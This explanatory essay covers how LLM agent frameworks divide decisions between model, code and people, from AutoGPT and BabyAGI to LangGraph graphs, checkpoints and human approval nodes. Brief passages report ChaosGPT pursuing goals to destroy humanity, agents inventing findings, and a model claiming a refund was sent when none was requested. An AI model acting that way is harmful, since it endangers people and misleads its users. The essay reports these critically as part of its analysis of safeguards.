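# Agency and control in language-model agent frameworks, from AutoGPT to graph-based orchestration

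## Who decides the next step: loops, workflows and graphs explained

An agent framework is software that connects a language model to other programs, such as a search engine or a payment service, and determines who chooses each step of a job. That can be the model, the programmer who wrote the surrounding code, or a person watching the system run. Agency here means the share of these decisions that the designer leaves to the model, and control means the limits that code or a person sets on them. (AI control, a research field concerned with containing models that may work against their developers, is a separate subject.) AutoGPT, an open-source program released in 2023, left almost every step to the model. LangGraph, a library released within a year of AutoGPT, has the programmer lay out the permitted steps in advance.

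Saying that a model "decides" or "chooses" is shorthand. The model produces text, and the program around it uses that text to determine what to do next.

### From a single model call to a loop

Suppose a customer emails an online shop to say that a parcel due on Tuesday has not arrived. The shop's program sends the email to a language model with some instructions, and together they form the prompt. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes what happens next in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Software converts the prompt into tokens, which are integers standing for words or pieces of words. The model produces new tokens one after another, and software converts them back into text. This process is one model call. It may produce a courteous reply to the customer, but it cannot find out where the parcel is.

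To do that, the model needs a tool, which is a function that the programmer describes to it by name, purpose and inputs. The shop might offer one that takes an order number and returns the carrier's tracking record. Anthropic's guide for Claude developers, *How tool use works*, states: "The model never runs anything on its own." The model's output contains a structured request, a program carries it out, and the result goes into the next prompt. Every action therefore passes through ordinary code, which can block it.

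Repeat this until the model stops requesting tools, and the result is an agent loop:

```
messages = [instructions, customer_email]
repeat at most 20 times:
    reply = model(messages, tools)
    if reply requests no tool: return reply
    result = run(reply.tool, reply.inputs)
    messages = messages + [reply, result]
```

The model affects the loop at the third line, where its reply determines which tool runs, with what inputs, and whether the loop ends. The programmer wrote the list of tools and set the limit of 20 rounds. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* describes this kind of stopping condition as common practice. If the limit cuts the loop short, the program has no answer to send, so the programmer must plan for that case too.

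The last line increases the number of tokens the model has to process. In a loop like this one, the model keeps no memory between calls, so the program resends the whole record each time. If the first prompt has *p* tokens and each round adds *d*, the *n*th call processes *p* + (*n* − 1)*d* tokens, and all *n* calls together process *np* + *dn*(*n* − 1)/2. If the first prompt has 2,000 tokens and each round adds 1,000, the twentieth call processes 21,000 tokens and the whole run 230,000. Bolin concedes that the data sent grows with the square of the conversation's length, though the computation grows only in proportion to the length when the provider can reuse its work on the unchanged beginning of the prompt.

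The context window also puts a hard limit on the conversation's length. Anthropic's *Context windows* defines it as all the text a model can refer to when it generates a response, including the response itself. Anthropic's *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6* announced a window of one million tokens, but Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in answer to one request and fill the window. When a conversation passes a set length, Codex replaces the record with a shorter version and continues the loop from there.

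### Where the loop came from

The loop took its familiar form in *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), which gave Google's PaLM-540B model a few hand-written examples of reasoning, actions and the results of those actions in sequence, and had it continue the pattern on new tasks. For factual questions, the model had three actions: search for a Wikipedia page, look up a string on that page, and finish with an answer. In the paper's notation, an agent picks an action from a set *A* based on its context, which is the record of earlier observations and actions. ReAct enlarges that set to *A* ∪ *L*, where *L* is the space of language. An element of *L*, called a "thought", changes nothing in the outside world, but it is added to the context and so influences later choices. The paper acknowledges the robot-control system Inner Monologue as a close predecessor.

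How much this helped depended on the task. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from at least two Wikipedia passages, ReAct answered 27.4% correctly, against 25.7% for actions without thoughts and 29.4% for reasoning without actions. The gain was much larger in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, where ReAct completed 71% of games with the best of six prompts, against 45% for the best prompt without thoughts. Yao and colleagues sorted a sample of failed HotpotQA runs by hand and attributed 47% to reasoning errors, including runs in which the model got stuck repeating the same thoughts and actions. They capped runs at seven steps, and their best HotpotQA score, 35.1%, came from a hybrid in which a rule outside the loop switched the model to reasoning alone if it had no answer by then.

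ReAct's scores are better established than the explanation for them. Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, reran ALFWorld with altered prompts. When they moved all the thoughts in the examples to the front, so that reasoning no longer alternated with action, GPT-4's success rate rose from 23.3% to 43.3%. When the examples showed a different chore from the one the model had to do, success rates fell sharply. They conclude that the models relied on close resemblance between example and task, and that the content of the thoughts hardly mattered. Their results for Claude Opus fit this conclusion poorly, because its success rate fell from 56.6% to 30% when they replaced the thoughts with an empty stock phrase.

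Their criticism applies only to the reasoning text and not to the loop, since in every variant the model still acted and received the game's response. The dependence on hand-written examples probably also matters less now. Anthropic reports training Claude on thousands of successful runs with certain standard tools, so a developer who uses those tools starts with a model already trained on their format.

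### Six levels, and one late parcel

Most systems in use give the model less freedom than the loop does, or put limits on the loop. The best-known scale of this freedom comes from Harrison Chase, co-founder of LangChain, the company behind LangGraph. In the conference talk *Building Context-Aware Reasoning Applications with LangChain and LangSmith*, Chase (2023) set out six levels based on who makes each of three decisions.

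| Level | Who decides the output of a step | Who decides which step comes next | Who decides which steps exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Programmer | Programmer | Programmer |
| Single model call | Model | Programmer | Programmer |
| Chain | Model | Programmer | Programmer |
| Router | Model | Model, with no way back | Programmer |
| State machine | Model | Model, in a loop | Programmer |
| Autonomous agent | Model | Model | Model |

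Chase treated the scheme as provisional. It is a classification that isn't based on measurement, and it comes from a company that sells tools for building such systems. But *What is an AI agent?* (Ou, 2026), on LangChain's site, still uses the same levels and decisions. The late parcel example shows how much the designer must foresee at each level.

In plain code, the shop's program looks for an order number and a word such as "late" or "missing", fetches the tracking record and pastes the status into a template. The designer can predict every word of every reply, and can also predict the failures. A customer who writes "still no sign of my daughter's birthday present" gets nothing useful. A single model call can handle that email. The program puts the email and the order record into one prompt and sends the customer the model's reply. The designer still knows that the program will make exactly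 one call, but can no longer predict the wording, which may include a promise of compensation that the shop never approved.

A chain divides the work into steps. One model call extracts the order number, code fetches the tracking record, and a second model call writes the reply from it. The designer knows the number and order of the steps in advance and can test each one separately. A chain tends to fail when an input needs different steps, because an email about two parcels goes through the same steps as an email about one.

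With a router, the first model call sorts the email into one of four classes (say late, damaged, refund wanted and everything else), and code then starts the chain for that class. The designer can list all four paths and say where each ends, but can't predict which one a particular email will take. If the model sorts an email wrongly, the reply will be fluent but address the wrong problem.

A state machine also lets the model go back to an earlier step. Suppose the states are "find the order", "check tracking", "draft", "review" and "send". The model may move from "review" to "send" or back to "draft". In "find the order", it may write to the customer for the missing number and wait. It cannot jump from "find the order" to "send", because the code doesn't allow that move. The designer can say which sequences will never happen, but not how long a run will last. Chase (2024), in *What is a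 "cognitive architecture"?*, points out that a router inside a loop could in theory call the model endlessly.

At the top level, the system receives a goal, such as "settle this complaint", and some general means of pursuing it. The model may look up the customer's order first or last. It may find that no tool works with the carrier's website, write a short program that does, and keep that program for the next email. LangChain's standard example of this level is Voyager, a system that played Minecraft and stored the skills it acquired as reusable code. The designer can predict very little about which steps the model will take, and has to rely on restrictions in the surrounding software.

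The six-line loop has no settled place on this scale. Chase (2023), in *OpenAI's Bet on a Cognitive Architecture*, put this kind of loop, with developer-supplied tools, at the top. By mid-2024 he had reserved that level for systems that change their own tools, prompts or code, while LangChain's *What is an agent?* classed a system that only decides whether to continue or finish as a state machine. The later reading is right by the last column of the table, since a programmer wrote the list of tools. The distinction is weaker when one of those tools is very general. Codex, for example, has a tool that runs shell commands the model writes, so its list of tools hardly limits which steps are possible.

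Programmers often draw these designs as graphs, in which nodes are steps and edges are the permitted moves between them. A chain is a line, a router is a fork, and a state machine has at least one edge that leads back. In graph orchestration, the programmer writes the system as a graph, and a separate program, the orchestrator, keeps track of the current node and starts the next. The free loop can be drawn as a graph too, with one node for the model call and another for the tool, but the drawing would be nearly useless because all the interesting choices happen inside the model-call node.

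Most designs that give the model less than full control are called workflows. Anthropic defines a workflow as a system in which code written in advance sets the paths, and an agent as one in which the model directs its own process and use of tools. It says workflows offer predictability and consistency for well-defined tasks, while agents offer flexibility when the number of steps can't be predicted. Anthropic classes routers as workflows, but LangChain calls any system an agent if a model decides its control flow, the order in which its steps run, and so counts a router as a weak agent. A workflow can also contain a loop. In one of Anthropic's examples, one model call drafts a text and a second criticises it, and the two steps repeat in a fixed order.

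### Three questions inside the word "autonomy"

People who call a system "autonomous" may be referring to who picks the next step, which actions the system permits regardless of who picks them, or when a person must approve an action. Chase's levels address only who picks the next step.

In Codex, two settings outside the loop limit what the agent can do. The sandbox restricts the files and network connections a command can reach, and the approval mode determines when the user must consent. A user can change either setting mid-conversation; the program adds a message about the new rules, and the same loop continues. The sandbox covers only the shell tool that comes with Codex. Tools that a user connects from elsewhere have to enforce their own limits, so two actions in the same run can be subject to different restrictions.

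On the third question, *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) grades systems by the user's role, beginning with an operator who makes the decisions while the agent acts. According to the version published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, developers can set the level deliberately, whatever the model's ability, and need not let it rise as models improve.

Two versions of the shop's system show why the questions need separate answers. The first is a fixed chain. A model call reads the order number and price from the email, code refunds that amount, and a second call writes an apology. The model never chooses a step, but the payment tool has no upper limit and nobody checks the refund before it goes out, so a misread price or a fraudulent email costs the shop whatever sum the first call extracted. The second version is a loop. The model can consult the customer's order and the tracking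 record in any order, up to the limit on rounds, and can save a draft for a clerk to read. It has far more choice of steps than in the chain, yet the worst it can do is waste computing and the clerk's time. ReAct was a similarly harmless loop. Yao and colleagues confined it to Wikipedia and a simulated shop, where the model could not edit articles or make real purchases.

A designer can give a system too much agency or too little. A system has excessive agency, a term used by the security foundation OWASP, when it has more tools, permissions or independence than its task needs, so that a mistake can do damage. With restricted agency, it has so little freedom that it fails whenever a task departs from what its designer foresaw. Ou warns about a problem similar to restricted agency, in which fixed paths break the first time the input changes, and about the needless unpredictability of using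 an agent where a workflow would do.

A system can have both faults at once. The refund chain cannot handle an email that lacks an order number, and it will pay a refund when an email contains a lie. Letting the model choose more of the steps, such as writing back to ask for the number, would fix the first fault. The second requires a limit on the payment tool or a clerk's approval, however the designer arranges the steps.

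## AutoGPT and BabyAGI: open-ended agents in 2023

Toran Bruce Richards, the founder of a video game company called Significant Gravitas, published AutoGPT on GitHub on 30 March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. AutoGPT used the agent loop described above, a concept its documentation calls fairly simple. Its scope set it apart. A user could type "increase net worth" and the program would give the model web search, access to files, a way to run code and a command for posting on Twitter. BabyAGI, which the investor Yohei Nakajima released at about the same time, used a different cycle built around a to-do list.

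### One cycle of AutoGPT

AutoGPT's code changed from week to week. In a copy from spring 2023, before version 0.4.0, the setup script prompts the user for the agent's name, a description of its role and up to five goals. A user who enters nothing gets "Entrepreneur-GPT", whose goals are to increase net worth, grow a Twitter account, and develop and manage several businesses. The script accepts any text as a goal and has no field for criteria to judge whether the agent has reached it.

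AutoGPT's prompt generator then adds constraints, commands and advice. One constraint is "No user assistance". Another is that short-term memory holds about 4,000 words, so the model should save important information to files at once. The 20 listed commands let the model search Google, find answers on a web page, read, write and delete files, copy a code repository, run a Python file, generate an image, send a tweet, start other GPT agents and exchange messages with them, do nothing, or declare the task complete. User settings can add shell commands and downloads. The advice includes a reminder that every command has a cost and that the model should use as few steps as possible.

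Auto-GPT's prompt listed nearly the same commands whatever the task. *Dissecting Auto-GPT's prompt*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, reproduces the prompt of an agent whose only goal was to write a short story about flowers. The prompt still included the commands for searching the web and starting other agents.

The model had to answer in JSON, a text format that other programs can read. Yang, Yue and He (2023), in *Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making*, printed several such answers from a simulated online shop. In one run the agent was looking for a two-pack of pink hair towels under $20. The answer had this form:

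```
{ "thoughts": { "text": ..., "reasoning": ..., "plan": ..., "criticism": ... },
  "command":  { "name": "click", "args": { "tool_input": "B08G14B779" } } }
```

In the "reasoning" field, GPT-4 wrote that the first item matched the description and cost $4.99. The "plan" was to click on it, review the details and buy it. The "criticism" field was meant for self-criticism, but GPT-4 used it to reject a suggestion to return to the search page. Only the "command" part had any effect outside the conversation. The rest corresponds to the thoughts in ReAct, under fixed headings.

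AutoGPT's main loop reads the command from the model's answer, first trying several repairs if the format is broken. It then prints the command and its arguments and waits for the user. Typing "y" runs the command, "y -5" approves five commands in advance, and "n" ends the program. If the user types anything else, the program skips the command and adds the text to the record as feedback. In an earlier version, the user had to type "NEXT COMMAND" after each action.

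By default, the model chose each step and a person approved it, although AutoGPT's early README described the program as GPT-4 "running fully autonomously". An optional continuous mode removed the approval. The README advised against using it because the agent might run forever or do things the user would not normally authorise. A separate setting could cap the number of rounds. Without that cap, a continuous run ended only when the model issued the "task complete" command, the user interrupted it or the program crashed.

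### What the model could remember

After each command, the program combines the model's answer, the command's result and any feedback into one text and stores it. Grootendorst's *Decoding Auto-GPT* describes this step as saving embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts of similar meaning close together. Before the next call, the program finds the ten stored texts most relevant to the last nine messages and adds them to the prompt as events from the agent's past. An early version of the prompt instead had the model manage memory itself, using commands to add, overwrite and delete memories.

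The memory lookup compensated for limited space in the prompt. AutoGPT's prompt-building code reserves 1,000 tokens for the answer and lets the instructions and retrieved memories take up to 2,500. With a limit of 4,000 tokens, roughly the context window of GPT-3.5 at the time, that can leave about 500 tokens, or some 375 words, for the record of recent steps. The program fills this space from the newest message backwards and stops at the first message that doesn't fit. If the latest result is too long, the prompt includes none of the recent record, and the result can reach the model only through the memory lookup.

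This helps explain the complaint about endless loops. After an agent reads a long file, its next prompt may contain no sign that it did, so it may well read the file again. The lookup could help, but an agent stuck on one search would mostly retrieve memories of that search, which might lead the model to stop repeating it or to continue the pattern. The programmers also noted in a comment in the main loop that memories and old messages can make the model lose track of its immediate task, so every prompt ends with an instruction to determine the next command.

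### BabyAGI's three calls

BabyAGI starts with an objective and one task. Its original version, much shorter than AutoGPT, repeats three model calls:

```
tasks = [first_task]
while tasks is not empty:
    task   = remove the first item from tasks
    result = model("do this task", objective, task, related earlier results)
    save result
    tasks  = tasks + model("list new tasks", objective, task, result, tasks)
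    tasks  = model("put these in order", objective, tasks)
```

Suppose the online shop from the previous section gives BabyAGI the objective "reduce complaints about late parcels" and the task "list the likely causes". The execution call returns a list of causes. The creation call takes that list and returns three new tasks: compare carriers, rewrite the delivery estimates and survey customers. The prioritisation call reorders these tasks, and the cycle repeats with the first one.

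BabyAGI does not fit neatly on Chase's scale of autonomy. The programmer fixed the order of the three calls, so the control flow looks like a chain inside a loop. But the model writes and sorts the task list, so it decides what the tasks are and which comes next. A diagram of the code would therefore not show which tasks the system would carry out.

The design has two weaknesses that follow from the code. The execution call in the original version had no tools, so it could only produce text. If the top task is to survey customers, the model cannot send a survey, but it may invent plausible findings. The program saves these findings, and later calls use them as if they were real. The task list also tends to grow. If each round completes one task and adds *k* new ones, after *n* rounds the list holds 1 + *n*(*k* − 1) tasks. With three new tasks per round, the list holds 41 tasks after 20 rounds.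 The model could propose fewer tasks over time, or none, but no step in the cycle checks whether the shop has met its objective.

### The rush, ChaosGPT and the complaints

AutoGPT became the top trending repository on GitHub soon after its release, and by about the end of May 2024 it had 42,900 forks. Digital Trends' *What is Auto-GPT?* attributed the excitement to the program's ability to "self-prompt", whereas ChatGPT users had to think of each prompt themselves. People set up agents to research headphones, outline a podcast and collect recipes. Significant Gravitas, the company behind AutoGPT, raised $12 million in October 2023.

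The most notorious agent was ChaosGPT. Its user filled all five goal slots, telling it to wipe out the human race, take over the world, spread chaos, manipulate people into submission and become immortal. According to press reports in April 2023, the agent looked up information about nuclear weapons and posted hostile tweets about people. Both actions used commands from the ordinary list. Searching and tweeting took the agent no closer to its goals, so the episode is poor evidence of what such an agent could achieve. But it showed that the setup accepted any goal a user typed, so the only limits on the agent were the model's own refusals, its tools and the person at the approval prompt.

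Reviewers soon complained that the agents got stuck in loops, invented facts and cost too much. Will Knight of *Wired* asked AutoGPT to find a public figure's email address, and it did not find the right one. Avram Piltch of *Tom's Hardware* wrote that the program might be too autonomous to be useful, because it asked no clarifying questions and gave users no way to correct it. At least in the version described above, the last criticism applies mainly to continuous mode, since users could otherwise type a correction at every step. In the early README, Richards had called AutoGPT "just an experiment", doubted that it would do well in complex business settings, and invited anyone who found otherwise to share the results.

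### Two sums about fifty steps

In 2023 OpenAI charged $0.03 per 1,000 input tokens and $0.06 per 1,000 output tokens for GPT-4 with its standard context window of about 8,000 tokens. At those prices, a run of 50 steps that each send 7,000 tokens and return 500 would cost $10.50 for input (50 × 7 × $0.03) and $1.50 for output (50 × 0.5 × $0.06), for a total of $12, or 24 cents a step. The README estimates that a full day of development could cost $20, which is enough for about 83 such steps.

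The simple loop in the previous section resends its whole record, so each call costs more than the one before. AutoGPT cut the record to fit, so the cost per step levelled off once the prompt was full. But these cuts also caused the forgetting described above, and an agent that forgot its last step could spend another 24 cents repeating it. According to AutoGPT's July 2023 announcement, GPT-4 cost about 20 times as much as GPT-3.5, so the same run would cost roughly 60 cents with GPT-3.5.

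If each step of a 50-step run succeeds with probability 0.95, the chance that all 50 succeed is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. People often use this calculation to explain why long agent runs fail, but it assumes that errors are independent and that one error ruins the run.

Neither assumption holds in general. Errors may cluster on hard tasks, in which case more than 8% of runs finish without an error at the same average reliability. The agent may also recover from errors, which matters more. If it detects and repairs half its errors immediately, the chance of lasting damage at each step falls from 5% to 2.5%, and the chance of a successful run rises to 28%. If it repairs four errors in five, the chance of success is 61%. A loop makes such repairs possible because the model receives the result of each action before it chooses the next, whereas a fixed chain may pass the error on.

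However, a model must recognise an error before it can repair it. In a September 2023 analysis of what makes an agent perform or fail, AutoGPT's developers wrote that agents commonly did not notice when an action had gone wrong and carried on as if it had worked. For such an agent, 8% is a better estimate than 61%.

### What the tests measured

Yang, Yue and He were among the first to test AutoGPT systematically. They used ALFWorld, the text game about household chores from the ReAct experiments, and WebShop, a simulated shop with more than a million products from Amazon's website. They entered each task as AutoGPT's goal and described each permitted action as a tool, with one to three examples of its use, because descriptions without examples had worked badly. They ran this setup with different language models.

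In a variation called Additional Opinions, a smaller model trained on examples of the task proposed an action before each step. The program added the proposal to the prompt with an instruction to use it as a reference, but the language model could choose a different action. The table gives the share of tasks each arrangement completed correctly.

| Arrangement | ALFWorld, 134 games | WebShop, 50 tasks |
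|---|---|---|
| Trained model alone | 30.6% | 22.7% |
| AutoGPT with GPT-4 | 48.5% | 24% |
| AutoGPT with GPT-4 and one suggestion | 51.5% | 30% |
| AutoGPT with GPT-3.5 | 7.5% | 12% |
| AutoGPT with GPT-3.5 and one suggestion | 3.0% | 20% |
| AutoGPT with Claude | 8.2% | 14% |
| AutoGPT with Claude and one suggestion | 9.0% | 24% |

Yang and colleagues concluded that AutoGPT with GPT-4 could outperform models trained for the task and had potential for practical use. The ALFWorld result supports the comparison well, since GPT-4 won 65 games to the trained model's 41, even though it was limited to 35 steps and the trained model to 50. On WebShop the gap is less than one task. The suggestion helped GPT-4 win four more games in ALFWorld, which is too few to mean much alone. The WebShop gains are larger and appear for all three language models, and five suggestions at once raised GPT-4 to 32%.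 In practical use, an agent that fails half of a set of simple household chores would still need someone to check its work.

*GAIA* (Mialon and colleagues, 2023) reported weaker results for AutoGPT on its benchmark of questions that require web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning, and that have short, checkable answers. People answered about nine in ten correctly. AutoGPT with GPT-4 correctly answered roughly one in seven of the easiest questions, almost none at the middle level and none at the hardest. GPT-4 did about twice as well on the easiest questions when a person picked suitable plugins for it.

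### Why the agents failed

The evidence is clearest for weak models as a cause of failure. Yang and colleagues kept the program and tasks the same but replaced GPT-3.5 with GPT-4, and success in ALFWorld rose from 7.5% to 48.5%. The reliability calculation suggests how a modest advantage at each step could produce such a large difference. If every run had taken the full 35 steps, and errors had been independent and fatal, these scores would correspond to about 93% reliability per step for GPT-3.5 and 98% for GPT-4. Vicuna, an open model they also tested, scored zero because it could not produce answers in the required format.

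Many users in 2023 were also running GPT-3.5, the weaker model, perhaps without realising it. In the spring version of the code, the main loop chose commands with whatever model the user had set as the "fast" one, normally GPT-3.5. According to its release note, AutoGPT version 0.4.4 made GPT-4 the default again and used it consistently for choosing commands. Some of the early disappointment may therefore have been due more to GPT-3.5 than to the open-ended design. The later success of open loops in coding, with much stronger models, supports this. But GPT-4 also failed half the ALFWorld games and three-quarters of the WebShop tasks, so the weaker model cannot be the whole explanation.

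The models lacked some knowledge of the particular task. To follow an instruction to heat a mug, a player must know how to heat things in this game, and Yang and colleagues observed that Claude and GPT-3.5 struggled to work that out. They suspected that examples of complete games would have helped. ReAct's prompts contained such examples, and its best prompt reached 71% in ALFWorld with PaLM-540B. The two experiments differ in too many ways for a strict comparison, but the gap is consistent with Verma and colleagues' later finding that these models depended heavily on examples close to the task.

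Poor memory was the popular explanation in 2023. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, blamed the finite context window for the way AutoGPT went "off the rails". The token arithmetic above gives good reason to think that forgetting caused some of the loops, especially with GPT-3.5. It is hard to tell how many, because Yang and colleagues varied the model and the advice but not the memory. By September 2023, AutoGPT's own developers had written that their memory system used more tokens and might improve performance only in long runs.

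The small trained model in ALFWorld also got stuck in loops, though it had no open-ended goals and no list of 20 commands to manage. It often walked to the same cabinet or shelf dozens of times until it ran out of steps.

GPT-3.5 usually failed in ALFWorld by stopping too soon. Yang and colleagues report a completion rate of 86.6%, which seems to count the runs that the model itself ended as finished, but only 7.5% of its runs succeeded. Claude's rates were 79.1% and 8.2%. These agents needed an outside check on whether they had finished, which more memory would not have provided. The trained model had such a check because the game's reward signal determined when its task was complete.

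That makes missing feedback a strong candidate, particularly for the goals that people typed into AutoGPT. After a model clicks on the wrong product, the next page shows which product it chose, but after it writes a business plan, the file command returns only a confirmation that the file was saved. AutoGPT tried to address this with a "criticism" field, but the same model filled it in from the same prompt, so the model was likely to miss the errors it had just made.

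The experiment with suggestions shows that outside information could help only if it was good and the model could judge it. In WebShop, where the trained model's advice was useful, one suggestion raised GPT-3.5 from 12% to 20%, while a random suggestion lowered it to 6%. In ALFWorld, the trained model kept recommending the repetitive moves that had hurt its own performance. GPT-4 ignored 85% of this advice and did slightly better than before. GPT-3.5 ignored 77% of it but often started repeating moves too, and its wins fell from ten games to four. The suggestions came before an action rather than reporting its result, so they test the value of feedback only indirectly.

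Of the explanations for the agent's failures, excessive freedom is the one these experiments test least. Yang and colleagues gave the agent only the actions that each environment allowed, so an overlong command list cannot explain its failures there. But the model still chose every step. Measuring the effect of that freedom would have required running GPT-4 on the same tasks with the sequence of steps fixed in code, which they did not do.

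Their WebShop results, however, hint that structure may help. The trained system there used separate components to write the search query and to choose among products and options. Its two small models came within one task of GPT-4 running in an open loop. But they had also been trained on the task and had up to 100 steps, against 20 for GPT-4, so the structure may explain little of their performance. GAIA's plugin result has a similar problem, since the person who picked the plugins contributed knowledge as well as restricting the choice. Chase later argued that such agents needed more constraints, and the AutoGPT project itself moved to a builder in which users connect ready-made blocks. Both changes seem to have been based more on experience of running open-ended agents than on any controlled comparison.

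## LangGraph and the move to explicit graphs, 2023–2024

LangChain's original library, which Chase started as a side project in 2022, let programmers either write a chain, whose steps run in a fixed order, or use AgentExecutor, a ready-made agent loop with the same logic as AutoGPT's. In January 2024 the company added LangGraph for designs that fall between the two.

In its launch post, *LangGraph* (2024), LangChain called the agent loop the simplest kind of agent and also the most ambitious, because it leaves nearly all the decisions to the model. It said that companies putting agents into production often needed more control. They might want an agent always to use a particular tool first, or to receive different instructions at different stages of a job.

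Chains gave them that control but could not return to an earlier step. Suppose a program searches a company's documents and has a model write an answer from the results. If the search finds nothing useful, a chain writes the answer anyway, whereas a loop lets the model try a better query. LangChain wanted a design that could loop while a person still decided how the loop was built. It called such designs state machines, which are one of the levels on Chase's scale.

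LangChain's *Announcing LangGraph v0.1 & LangGraph Cloud* (2024), which accompanied the stable release in June, also complained that AgentExecutor hid too many details from the developer. This second complaint is about access to the code and has little to do with the model's freedom. A programmer who writes the six-line loop by hand can change every line and still leave almost every decision to the model. The announcement treated the two complaints as one under the heading "Balancing agent control with agency". It cited praise from customers such as Replit and Norwegian Cruise Line as support but gave no before-and-after measurements of reliability.

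### State, nodes and edges

A LangGraph program starts with its state, a set of named fields that every step can read and change. The programmer gives each field an update rule, which LangChain now calls a reducer. If a field holds the value *a* and a step returns *b*, the overwrite rule stores *b*, and the append rule stores *a* followed by *b*.

In the online shop's system, the list of messages needs the append rule, because otherwise each step would erase the messages from earlier steps. A field for the model's refund request should use the overwrite rule. Under the append rule, an abandoned request for $80 would stay in the field next to the corrected request for $18, and a badly written payment step might pay both.

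LangGraph keeps the state separate from the prompt. AutoGPT kept its recent record in the prompt and cut it to fit, so the agent could lose track of what it had just done. In LangGraph, a step can send the model only the last few messages while other data, such as an order number, stays in its own field for later steps to use.

Each step is a node, an ordinary function that receives the state and returns the fields it changes. The function may call a model, search a database or run a few lines of arithmetic.

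Edges determine which node runs next. A normal edge always leads to the same node. A conditional edge has three parts: the node it starts from, a function that returns a label, and a mapping from each label to a node. The function can be plain code or can call a model. A special node named END stops the run.

This is the agent loop from the first section, written as a graph:

```
class State(TypedDict):
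    messages: Annotated[list, operator.add]    # append
    refund: dict                               # overwrite

graph = StateGraph(State)
graph.add_node("model", call_model)
graph.add_node("tools", run_tools)
graph.add_edge(START, "model")
graph.add_edge("tools", "model")
graph.add_conditional_edges("model", next_step,
                            {"act": "tools", "finish": END})
app = graph.compile()
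```

When the email about the late parcel arrives, the "model" node sends it to the language model and appends the reply to the messages. `next_step` then checks the reply. If it contains a tool request, `next_step` returns "act", which the mapping routes to the "tools" node. That node might fetch the tracking record and append it to the messages, and the normal edge then leads back to "model". Otherwise, `next_step` returns "finish" and the run ends.

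The last line compiles the graph, turning the description into a program that can run. According to LangChain's current reference page, *Graph API*, compilation also checks the structure for faults such as orphaned nodes. It can't check whether the edges make sense for the shop.

### Saving, pausing and stopping

LangGraph runs a graph in rounds called super-steps, a scheme it takes from Google's Pregel system. Nodes that run in parallel share a super-step, while sequential nodes run in separate ones. If the programmer attaches a checkpointer, LangGraph saves a checkpoint after every super-step, which contains a copy of the state and records which node is due to run next.

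LangChain's *Checkpointers* gives the example of a graph in which node A runs and then node B. One run produces four checkpoints: an empty one, one with the user's input, one after A and one after B. If the program crashes while B is running, it can restart from the third checkpoint without repeating A. By default, LangGraph saves the full value of every field at each checkpoint, so storage grows quickly in long runs. If each of 100 steps adds one message, the checkpoints together contain 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 messages. A newer option, still in beta, saves only the changes.

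A developer can also rerun the graph from an earlier checkpoint, which LangChain calls time travel. The nodes after that checkpoint run again, including their model calls and requests to outside services. The model may therefore make different choices, and a node that pays refunds may pay the same refund twice.

Checkpoints also let the program wait for a person. LangChain's *Interrupts* describes a function, `interrupt()`, that a node can call with a question such as "Do you approve this refund?" LangGraph then saves the state and stops. The program can shut down while it waits. When the answer arrives, whether an hour or a week later, LangGraph loads the state and passes the answer to the node. Interrupts have no built-in deadline, so if the clerk never answers, the customer's case stays paused until the shop notices.

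The node starts again from its beginning, not from the line where it stopped, so any code before the question runs twice. A node that emails the clerk and then calls `interrupt()` will send the email again when the clerk replies, and one that issues the refund before asking will pay it twice. LangChain advises programmers to make every step safe to repeat, for instance by giving each payment a unique key so that the payment service can recognise a second attempt and ignore it. This matters even without a pause, because a crash after the payment but before the next checkpoint also makes the node run again.

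LangGraph stops endless loops with a recursion limit, which caps the number of super-steps in a run and raises an error when the run exceeds it. Since version 1.1.4 the default has been 10,007. Each round of the graph above takes two super-steps, so the default allows about 5,000 model calls. At the 24 cents per step calculated earlier for AutoGPT with GPT-4, those calls would cost about $1,200, so the default is too high to be useful as a budget. To match the 20 rounds of the original loop, the programmer would have to set the limit to 40 and write code to handle the error.

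### Adding a lookup and an approval

The two-node graph gives the model as much freedom as the plain loop. Suppose the shop finds that the model sometimes answers a customer without checking the order and sometimes offers unauthorised refunds. The programmer can fix the first problem by adding a "lookup" node that runs before the first model call. The node takes the order number from the email, fetches the order and the tracking record, and appends both to the messages. If it finds no order number, it appends a note saying so, and the model can ask the customer for one.

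For the refunds, the programmer moves the refund function from the "tools" node to its own "refund" node. The only edge to that node comes from a new "approve" node, which shows a clerk the order and the amount and waits. If the clerk agrees, the "refund" node issues the refund. If the clerk refuses, the "approve" node appends the reason to the messages, and the model has to find another answer. LangChain published examples of both kinds of change, a forced first tool and a human check before tool calls, when it launched LangGraph.

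The table lists every move that each version permits.

| From | Plain loop | With lookup | With lookup and approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| START | model | lookup | lookup |
| lookup | – | model | model |
| model | tools, END | tools, END | tools, approve, END |
| tools | model | model | model |
| approve | – | – | refund, model |
| refund | – | – | model |
| Permitted moves | 4 | 5 | 9 |

In the full version, a typical run about a lost parcel goes through seven nodes: lookup, model, tools (to read the carrier's loss policy), model, approve, refund and model. Under LangChain's rule, the run saves nine checkpoints. The clerk decides after the sixth checkpoint, so a crash while the clerk is thinking loses no completed work.

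The table also shows why the size of a graph is a poor measure of the model's freedom. The plain loop has only one possible path for any given number of rounds, because "model" and "tools" alternate. The full version has three ways back to the model after each call: through the tools, through an approved refund or through a refused one. A run of five rounds can therefore follow 3⁵ = 243 different paths, yet the model has less freedom than in the plain loop. The plain loop had just as many possible events, but they happened inside the "tools" node, where the graph didn't show them, and they included refunds that no clerk had seen.

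### What the edges guarantee

A reader can check two facts about the full version without running it. The only move out of START leads to "lookup", so the lookup must finish before any model call. The only move into "refund" comes from "approve", so every run that reaches "refund" must first pass through the approval node. Both facts hold for any model and any email, including one written to deceive the model. An instruction in the prompt can't guarantee either. If a model obeys "always check the order first" 99% of the time, about 100 of every 10,000 customers will receive an answer without a check of their order.

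The guarantee covers only the sequence of nodes, not what happens inside them. The lookup may fetch the wrong order because the customer mistyped a digit. The model may misread the tracking record, or request a refund of $180 for an $18 order, and a hurried clerk may approve it. The model may also write "your refund is on its way" and end the run without requesting one, because the graph always allows it to go from "model" to END. The programmer could add a review node before END, but if that node relies on another model call, it can make mistakes too.

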